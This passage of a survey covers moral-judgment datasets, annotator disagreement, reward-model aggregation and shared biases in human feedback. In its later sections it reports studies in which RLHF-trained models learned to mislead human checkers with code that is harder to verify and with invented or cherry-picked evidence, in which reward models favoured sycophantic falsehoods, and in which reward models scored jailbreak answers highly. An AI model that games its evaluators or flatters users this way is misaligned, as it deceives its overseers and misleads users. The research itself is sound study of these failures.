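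The researchers also made 10,000 simpler items, which they called dilemmas, by pairing short descriptions of actions at random. Five crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the remark in the library.

We can't expect a model to match every majority verdict, because a handful of voters may not represent the community. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an ideal predictor that is given the share of the whole community that would reach each verdict, but not who happened to vote. The agreement ceiling compares predictions with individual labels, while this estimate can also compare them with the majority label.

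The method starts with a guess about how opinion is usually distributed, fitted to the whole dataset. It then updates that guess for each item using the item's votes. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and, before anyone votes, every split of opinion is equally likely. If five people vote 5 to 0, the chance that most of the community shares their verdict is 98 percent. The chance that most of the community agrees with the majority is 89 percent for a 4 to 1 vote and 66 percent for a 3 to 2 vote. If half the items in a dataset were 5 to 0, a quarter 4 to 1 and a quarter 3 to 2, an ideal predictor, which always gives the community's majority verdict, would match the majority label about 88 percent of the time.

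The calculation assumes that people vote independently. The researchers counted only direct replies to the original post, but Reddit users can read earlier comments, and some voters may have been influenced by them. That would make opinion look more united than it was and make the estimate too high.

Lourie and colleagues report F1 scores, which reward a model both for finding the cases that deserve each verdict and for avoiding false alarms:

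| Task | Best model | Human | Estimated best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anecdotes | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Pairs of short actions | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

The models nearly matched people on short actions but did far worse on whole stories. Lourie and colleagues think the stories were hard mainly because the models could not follow complicated narratives, and less because they lacked basic moral judgment.

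Some of the success on short actions came from vocabulary. A simple program using only words and short phrases scored 0.643. Actions described with the verb "ruining" were the worse choice in 92 of 110 pairs, so a model could often judge those pairs correctly from the verb alone. But few verbs were this informative. The most common verb, "wanting", belonged to the better action only 57 percent of the time.

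### Delphi and its critics

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington combined several of these datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments. They used it to train Delphi, a model that gives a moral verdict on any situation a user types in (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Delphi correctly predicted the labels of 92.8 percent of unseen examples from this collection, compared with 60.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. It could also respond to small changes in context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

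The 1.7 million judgments represent far fewer independent opinions. About 87 percent come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, which Jiang and colleagues multiplied by rewriting actions as questions, adding details of the situation and reversing the judgments. They trained the model on each rule's verdict but not on the estimate of how many people would agree with it, so a rule that half the country rejects could have the same label as one that everybody accepts.

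The variations in phrasing were partly meant to stop Delphi from changing its verdict when only the grammar changed, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model remained inconsistent and had pervasive biases. Its 92.8 percent accuracy was on examples built the same way as the training data, so it did not measure how Delphi would handle questions from the public.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to both the data and the project itself. They pointed out that many of the labels are not moral judgments. Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy is health advice, and its answer that Mormons should not drink coffee is a religious rule. A question such as "should I do my homework?" can be about a person's wishes, goals or obligations, and only obligations are an ethical matter.

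Talat and colleagues also argued that a model which issues verdicts cannot merely describe opinion. A survey can show that people disagree about an act, but Delphi outputs a verdict that the act is wrong. Diverse opinions are a strength in a survey, but a single set of verdicts built from conflicting opinions would have to contradict itself or leave some of them out. They added that averaging judgments cannot replace ethics, because people arrive at moral views through argument and sometimes by rejecting the majority view.

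In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answer that they aim only to describe moral common sense. They compare their method with a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist looks for patterns in many people's considered judgments. They accept that crowd workers may share prejudices, and note that Rawls later argued for correcting common opinion with principles of justice. They think a better system would combine learned judgments with such principles.

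This reply answers the complaint about averaging better than the one about verdicts. Jiang and colleagues can consistently claim that Delphi predicts what crowd workers think and leave open whether the workers are right. But a user who reads "It's wrong" sees a verdict, with no sign of who holds it or how many people disagree. The training data was also not purely descriptive. Jiang and colleagues made a moral decision, perhaps a good one, when they included a dataset of offensive social media posts partly to reduce racism and sexism in the model.

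### Naming the value at stake

Two people can agree that an act is wrong and disagree about why. The rules for the friend who stole include "People should not steal from others" and "It is bad to betray a friend". The theft breaks both rules, but only the first covers stealing from a stranger. A model cannot learn from the label "wrong" alone which reason to apply to the next case.

Some datasets label the moral values that a text expresses. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (Hoover et al., 2020) contains tweets labeled with concerns from moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty. Researchers have used it to train models that detect moral sentiment. The labels record which concerns a tweet expresses, but not whether the annotator shares them.

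The ValuePrism dataset lists several considerations for each situation. To build it, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (*Value Kaleidoscope*, 2024) selected 31,000 situations that users had typed into Delphi's public demo. GPT-4 then wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for these situations and labeled whether each one supports or opposes the act. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favor of it.

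People then checked a tenth of the dataset. All three checkers approved 91 percent of the values, rights and duties, and accepted the direction (support or oppose) for 87 percent. They rarely suggested anything GPT-4 had missed. In a separate study, 613 Americans judged a sample of the entries, and Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups. Some groups were small (34 participants were Hispanic, for example), so the study could have missed moderate differences.

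These figures show that people find GPT-4's suggestions reasonable, but not that they would have thought of the same values or given them the same weight. Someone who would never lie to a friend and someone who often does can both accept that honesty counts against lying. The dataset records which considerations conflict, but not how many people would put each one first.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (July 2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues had two annotators read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and pick the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The two chose the same value 62.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.582.

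Agreement was much higher when people only had to confirm a label. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) used an AI model to assign Schwartz's values to ValuePrism entries, and psychologists agreed with 95 percent of the assignments they checked. An entry could have more than one value, whereas the Russian annotators had to choose one of ten and may have rejected a second that they also found plausible. The difference between 95 and 62 percent therefore comes at least partly from the form of the question.

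It is also hard to compare agreement about values with agreement about right and wrong. A choice between ten values leaves more room to disagree than a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", and ETHICS kept only the verdicts that people shared. *JETHICS* allows a closer comparison. It reports an agreement figure of 0.74 for commonsense verdicts and 0.59 for whether a character trait fits someone's behavior. The items in the two parts differ, but the figures suggest that people agree more readily about whether an act is wrong than about which character trait it shows.

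The Russian study is also a real example of selection by agreement. Two AI models first labeled 43,165 candidate texts, and the researchers kept only the one-third for which both models chose the same value. From these, they took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. They used the models' shared choice as the reference answer, and both human annotators confirmed it for 611 of the 1,000 texts.

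Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 language models on the resulting 1,000 texts. On average, the models matched the reference answer 68.3 percent of the time. This rose to 70.6 percent on the 611 texts that both annotators had confirmed, so it must have been about 65 percent on the other 389. The increase is small, probably because the researchers had removed most of the unclear texts before any person saw them.

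About half of the models' mistakes were confusions between neighboring values in Schwartz's theory, twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce. When the reference answer was universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), models chose benevolence (care for people close to you) 29.5 percent of the time. They made the reverse mistake only 2.9 percent of the time, and a model with this bias could treat a demand for equal rights as a request for kindness.

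### Labels or general text

Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, full of praise and blame, before anyone trains them on moral labels. Several experiments help distinguish between the moral knowledge they gain from that writing and what they gain from the labels.

Forbes and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 XL only on Social Chemistry, with no pretraining on general text. People rated the relevance of the rules of thumb it generated at 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 3, barely above the 1.25 for rules picked at random. The ordinary version, pretrained on general text before training on the same labels, scored 2.53. A pretrained version with no training on the rules didn't produce anything resembling a rule of thumb. The labels taught the model what kind of answer to give, but much of the knowledge needed to give a relevant one came from pretraining.

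The ETHICS results show the same pattern. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same design and were trained on the same moral labels, but RoBERTa was first trained on about ten times as much general text. It scored 68.0 percent on average, compared with 56.1 percent for BERT. The amount of text was not the only factor, since a much simpler program that averaged representations of word meanings scored only 33.5 percent, even though those representations came from far more text than BERT was trained on.

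GPT-3 received no further training on ETHICS, and its prompt contained only 32 examples of short commonsense items. It scored 73.3 percent on the ordinary commonsense test, well below the 90.4 percent scored by RoBERTa, which had been trained on the dataset. On a harder version of the test, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than RoBERTa, 66.0 percent to 63.4. But Hendrycks and colleagues built that version from items that small versions of BERT and RoBERTa got wrong after training on the labels. The comparison therefore favors GPT-3, which has a different design and was less likely to make the same mistakes.

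Current models can recognise values without definitions or worked examples. Chetvergov and colleagues gave each model only the names of the ten values, and the best one, Google's Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference answer 85.9 percent of the time. It must have learned what "universalism" or "conformity" means from its earlier training. Besides training such models on general text, developers teach them to follow instructions and often train them on human preferences. The training text may also include public datasets such as ETHICS.

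Gemma scored higher than the individual human annotators, who chose the reference answer 78.1 percent of the time. This does not show that it recognises values better than people do, because AI models picked the reference answers, and models that learned from similar text may share habits that people lack. On 13 texts, the two human annotators agreed on a value that neither AI model had chosen, and the test marked a model wrong if it chose the annotators' value.

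## What training does with contested labels

Some developers remove the items that divide annotators, as ETHICS did. Those who keep them have to turn the conflicting labels into something a model can train on, usually by majority vote.

### Majority voting

Suppose five randomly chosen people each compare answers A and B. If 90 percent of the population prefers A, a majority of the five will prefer A 99 percent of the time. If only 55 percent prefers A, a majority will prefer A just 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one person.

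When the majority of the five labelers disagrees with the majority of the population, the cause is sampling error, which more labels reduce. If 55 percent of the population prefers A, the majority of a random sample of 101 people will also prefer A about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 people will do so more than 99.9 percent of the time. But 45 percent of the population still prefers B, however many labels the developer buys, and their preference is lost when only the majority's choice is recorded.

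Majority voting also makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs of responses, and in each pair 55 percent of people prefer response A. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on individual labels learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and correctly predicts that 55 percent prefer A. If each label is instead the majority vote of five people, A wins 59 percent of the time and the gap grows to 0.38. With 1,001 people per vote, A wins almost every time, and the model predicts that nearly everyone prefers A.

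Verdicts can also contradict each other when different people label similar items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most of the people who label the first find the phrase offensive, but most of those who label the second do not. The model then receives opposite labels for nearly the same text, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

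### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

Developers can train on every label instead of putting them to a vote. The reward model then has to give each answer a single score, even though the annotators want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions she received.

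They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. The proof follows from how training works. If every pair is compared equally often, the loss stops falling when, for each answer A,

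sum over other answers B of logistic(r_A − r_B) = sum over other answers B of P(A over B)

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for A, and the right side is A's actual win rate. The left side rises with A's score, so an answer that wins more often overall must get a higher score. This result holds for an ideal model with unlimited labels and complete freedom to score each answer.

Suppose 51 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 51 percent of the choices and beats C with 51 percent, while everyone prefers B to C. Fitting the formula to these choices, with A's score set to zero, gives:

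| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| A | 51% | 0 |
| C | 24.5% | −0.80 |

The model puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. It also predicts that 67 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 49 percent do.

B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 49 percent of people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favors answers acceptable to many people over answers with narrower majority support. Critics object that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

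B's victory also depends on C, which nobody ranks first, and this is harder to defend. If annotators compared only A and B, A would win. C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, in which case B wins because a near-copy of it was added. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the rule's known failures. Halpern and colleagues consider it especially likely with language models, which often word the same answer in several ways.

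If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins both of its contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The vote therefore changes which answer the chatbot will favor, even if the developer thinks of it as data cleaning.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a qualification by Xiao and colleagues, who showed that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if each comparison has a label from only one person. This is probably because a single label is a unanimous vote on that pair. If so, RLHF follows the majority of the recorded labels, which may differ from the majority in the population.

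Annotators can also gain by lying. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, A comes first with a win rate of 51 percent, ahead of C at 50 percent and B at 49 percent.

### Strong preferences and small majorities

Comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 percent. The average benefit rises by 1.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of comparisons.

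No training method can determine from comparisons alone whether a contested answer is good on average. If half the users gain 3 points from an answer and half lose 1, the answer is good on average and the labels split evenly. The labels also split evenly if half gain 1 point and half lose 3, which makes the answer bad on average.

Response noise does less damage than lasting differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if random variation affects every answer in the same way, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to annotators.

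Even a reward model that captures a split in people's preferences exactly can produce a one-sided chatbot. Halpern and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is smaller. Suppose the chatbot originally gives A and B equally often, and people prefer A by 55 to 45, so the score gap is 0.2. The trained chatbot then gives A 55 percent of the time if β is 1, 88 percent if β is 10, and 98 percent if β is 20.

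### How real reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, datasets in which they had traced most disagreement to taste and unclear requests. They compared the score gaps on 500 new pairs from each dataset, and also gave those pairs to an AI judge with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark.

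The score gaps below come from a model that predicts annotators' ratings directly, trained on the combined rating for each answer:

| Type of pair | Score gap, HelpSteer2 | AI judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 | AI judge picks a winner, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better answer | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Annotators diverge | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
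| Annotators diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

This model's reward gap on diverging pairs is about halfway between its gaps on ties and on agreed pairs, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones is slightly too strong here. But the gap widens when annotators on both sides feel strongly, which is when a developer would most want it to be small. The AI judge picked a winner on MultiPref's diverging pairs at least as often as on its agreed ones.

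Training the Bradley-Terry models on every label instead of only the majority label made them less confident on agreed and divided pairs alike. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the answer they scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent on agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 percent on ties. The change did not help them distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

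Zhang and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, which describe how annotators' scores would spread. The difference between two answers' scores then also has a distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the annotators' labels.

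Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79 percent of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20 percent ties, with 23 percent of people significantly preferring each answer. A Bradley-Terry model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

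The researchers measured how well each model picked the answer that annotators preferred, and how well it detected diverging pairs. For detection they used ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
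| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model improved detection by about 0.16 and lost little or no accuracy. The improvement looks larger than it is because the ordinary models scored below chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested Nemotron, a much larger public reward model, which scored 0.400 when they treated small gaps as the sign of divergence. If they had treated large gaps as the sign instead, it would have scored 0.600, nearly as high as the mean-and-variance model on the same data.

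Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used a distributional model to find conflicts that developers create themselves, such as the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's public preference data. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. A distributional model did worse, at 32 percent, when they used its average score. When they used the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some annotators would reject, the figure fell to 13 percent. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

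A predicted distribution doesn't show which views go together. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The pairs would also split evenly if all six rankings were equally common, so pairwise labels cannot distinguish two opposed camps from a wide mixture of tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof of this by Qin and colleagues, who found that developers need rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's contractors supplied such rankings, but a developer who splits them into anonymous pairs loses the extra information.

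### Down-weighting contested pairs

A developer who believes that most splits come from unreliable annotators will want to remove the disagreement instead of predicting it. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with a modern version of Dawid and Skene's method. They state their assumption: "A latent true preference exists." Their algorithm guesses the true label for each pair and uses the guesses to estimate how often each annotator reports it correctly. It then revises the guesses to give reliable annotators more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

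The team drops any pair whose estimated true label is a tie. This removed 29 percent of pairs from MultiPref and 32 percent from HelpSteer2, compared with about 12 percent of each when every annotator counted equally. The remaining pairs get more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, with 0.51 for a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable annotators and 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

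The team tested the method with DPO, which trains a model without a separate reward model. With the method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref won 38.3 percent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after an adjustment for length, up from 35.6 percent with ordinary DPO. Its score on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, though the score of a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Most of the Llama model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 came from re-estimating the labels, since it scored 37.5 percent with the re-estimated labels but no weighting.

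These gains don't show that the discarded labels were errors. Both benchmarks use AI judges, and Zhang and colleagues found that Arena-Hard's judging prompt favors one answer even when people disagree about which is better, so a chatbot gets no credit there for serving a minority preference.

Huang and colleagues say that the latent preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but their algorithm still treats annotators who depart from it as less reliable. Suppose four in five annotators like short answers and the rest like long ones. When length decides the choice, the algorithm will take the short answer as the latent preference and lower its estimate of the reliability of annotators who chose the long one. Their labels will then count for less on every pair, including pairs where they judge accuracy well.

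HelpSteer2's public data doesn't identify annotators, so the team used each label's position in the list as a substitute. "Annotator 4" may therefore be a different person on each item. The team found systematic differences between positions and took these as evidence that the substitute works. But NVIDIA added fourth and fifth annotators mainly when the first three disagreed, so the later positions may differ because a larger share of their items are disputed.

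### Keeping a range of agreement

Contested pairs may be worth keeping even if there is a true preference, because a model can learn the finest distinctions from the closest comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one pair, all 22 annotators chose the same summary, while in another they split 11 to 11 between two similar versions of a question about a road trip.

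The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that covered the range of agreement in the original data, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the full range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. That is unsurprising, since the label on a pair split 11 to 11 is random.

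The reward models also learned different qualities from the different training sets. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model tracked factual consistency with the source much better than the full-range model (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), while the full-range model was better at judging whether a summary selected the important content (0.74 against 0.51). This suggests that people agree when one summary gets the facts wrong, and that models need harder comparisons to learn what a summary should include. However, the model trained on the randomly chosen set, which also mixed levels of agreement, scored 0.69 on consistency, so the range of agreement cannot fully explain the difference.

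Gooding and Mansoor attribute disagreement largely to summaries being close in quality. Their approach would be less suitable for pairs on which people firmly want opposite things, because more training on those pairs cannot produce a single right answer.

### Modelling each annotator

Developers can avoid merging the labels by predicting each annotator's label separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. The model used one shared network to process the posts and a separate output for each annotator. When the researchers needed a single label, they took a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

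The model predicted the majority labels better than a model trained directly on them, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3. The spread of its predictions also matched the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. The researchers suggest that each annotator's labels are more consistent than the majority labels, but say this needs further study.

The method needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had labeled fewer than 1,000 training examples, and the model did worse than one trained the ordinary way on four of six emotions. Without those 29 people, it did slightly better on four of the six, though the results overlapped. Xu and Jurgens describe newer methods that represent each annotator as a list of numbers in a shared space instead of giving each a separate output. These methods can handle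 thousands of people with few labels each.

Such numbers are hard to inspect. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a written description. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short profile of the values that seem to explain them. Another model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

The researchers measured how much a profile captures by comparing prediction errors. Suppose the model's average loss is 1.0 with no information about a person, 0.8 with her earlier ratings, and 0.86 with only her profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.2 and the profile by 0.14, so the profile keeps 70 percent of the useful information. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments, the real profiles kept more than 70 percent. Demographic details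 added little except on political opinions, where party affiliation was informative.

People also fell into groups more neatly on some subjects than on others. Sorting them into just two profiles kept 60 percent of the useful information for chatbot safety and 51 percent for political opinions, but hate speech and moral judgments did not fit such simple groupings. The evidence is weakest for choices between chatbot answers. Sorensen and colleagues tested these with PRISM, but they had only about 8,000 usable ratings from it and based their main conclusions on the larger datasets.

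### Which remedies need repeated labels

Whether a remedy suits a dataset depends on why its annotators disagree. Most datasets lack evidence of this because they record only one label per person for each item. Repeat labels from the same people would provide it, by allowing a comparison of how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other.

| Remedy | Assumption about disagreement | Need for repeated labels |
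|---|---|---|
| Drop or down-weight contested pairs | Dissenting labels are mostly errors | Strong, because a dissenter who gives the same label again is probably not making a slip |
| Keep a range of agreement | Close comparisons contain useful information | Weak, because the developer can test the model on new comparisons |
| Predict the distribution | New annotators will split as earlier ones did | Weak for forecasting a split, strong for treating it as a difference in values |
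| Model each annotator or write value profiles | Each person has a stable standard | Strong, because a model could otherwise fit passing moods |

If a model can use a person's earlier ratings to predict the rest, that is partial evidence that she applies a stable standard, because random ratings would not help it do so. The model's errors are ambiguous, since they may come from her inconsistency or from views the model has failed to learn. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is a single correct answer to predict for each person only to the extent that she is consistent.

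Repeated labels would show how much a model could still improve. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80 percent of an annotator's choices between two answers. If she repeats her own choice 75 percent of the time, and is equally consistent on every pair, she gives her usual answer about 85 percent of the time ((1 + √(2 × 0.75 − 1)) / 2). No model could predict her labels better than that, so this one can improve by only about 5 percentage points. If she repeats her choice 95 percent of the time, the limit is about 97 percent, and most of the model's errors come from getting her preferences wrong.

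## When high agreement is misleading

Repeated labels can show that annotators are consistent, but not that they are right. For example, most people think a full moon near the horizon takes up more of the sky than one overhead. They agree with each other, they would say the same next month, and people in other countries see it too. Yet the moon is no larger in photographs taken near the horizon. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that well-known biases in reasoning may likewise mislead all the annotators of an item at once.

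### Errors that do not average out

Majority voting corrects independent mistakes by a few annotators, but it makes errors more likely when most people make the same mistake. Suppose annotators compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one, and each has a 40 percent chance of choosing the right one. A majority vote among five annotators will be right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 will be right only 2 percent of the time.

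A shared bias can even increase agreement. Suppose every annotator adds two points to an answer's rating if it sounds confident:

rating = quality + 2 × confident + error

Suppose each rating is the sum of the answer's quality, a 2-point bonus if the answer is confident, and random error. Half the answers are confident, and confidence is unrelated to quality. Quality and error each have a variance of 1, and so does the bonus (2² × 0.5 × 0.5). Two annotators share the quality and the bonus but not the error, so their ratings correlate at 2/3, or 0.67. Without the bonus, the correlation would be 1/2.

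| Correlation | Annotators ignore confidence | Annotators reward confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between two annotators | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Between one annotator and true quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Between the average of very many annotators and true quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A developer who looked only at agreement would hire the biased annotators. To detect the bias, she needs a check without the same bias, such as a program's test results or the judgment of someone who has time to look up the facts.

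### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowd workers' labels with a check of this kind. The workers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in answers from several language models. They agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that tends to be higher than kappa when one label is common.

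In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They also marked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Style of answer | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

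Workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew which hypothesis they were testing. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. But chance can't explain why workers flagged only about a fifth as many ordinary answers as the researchers did.

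Voting may have made the undercount worse. In the first experiment, four workers judged each answer, and the most common label became the final label. The second experiment used a similar method. If one worker looked up a claim and found it was false, the other three could outvote her. The agreement score comes from the first experiment, so it does not measure how well workers agreed about the authoritative answers in particular.

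Other workers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, and a refusal lowered them much more than a factual error did. Workers also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. This preference is partly reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

### Checks that everyone skips

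The clearest measurement of a shared error is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark had about 34 tests per problem and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all.

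Two students' judgments of programs correlated at 0.63, but students' judgments correlated with correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing their judgments had in common, two students' judgments would correlate at only 0.49², or about 0.24. The students must also have been responding to something else, probably whether the program passed the easy tests.

The researchers then trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the students' approval. Training raised the share of programs that students approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

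Training also raised the error rate of 35 experienced readers who had three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the readers' error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. With a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments, it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers.

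These were small models with 7 billion parameters, and the time limits made careless checking likely. The programming reward was also weak by design. People with more time would presumably catch more errors, but each label would then cost more.

### Flattery

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

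The team then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Five crowd workers compared a detailed correction of each misconception with a persuasive paragraph supporting it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

This experiment tests persuasion more than flattery, because the workers did not hold the misconceptions. They also could not look anything up. Sharma and colleagues compared the workers' judgments with the truth rather than with each other, so we can't tell how many of the errors were shared. They suggest combining more people's preferences, which would help only when fewer than half of the workers are fooled by a misconception.

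Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95 percent of the time. This may be partly because the bare correction gave no explanation. But for the hardest misconceptions, the model still scored the falsehood above a detailed correction 45 percent of the time.

An answer that agrees with the user may simply be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 examples. The team applied it to three sets of human preferences:

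| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more with the user | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak in all three datasets, and often strongest where the user was right. In Anthropic's data, agreeable answers had an advantage of 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For the same kind of invalid claim, agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but did slightly worse than other answers in Community Alignment.

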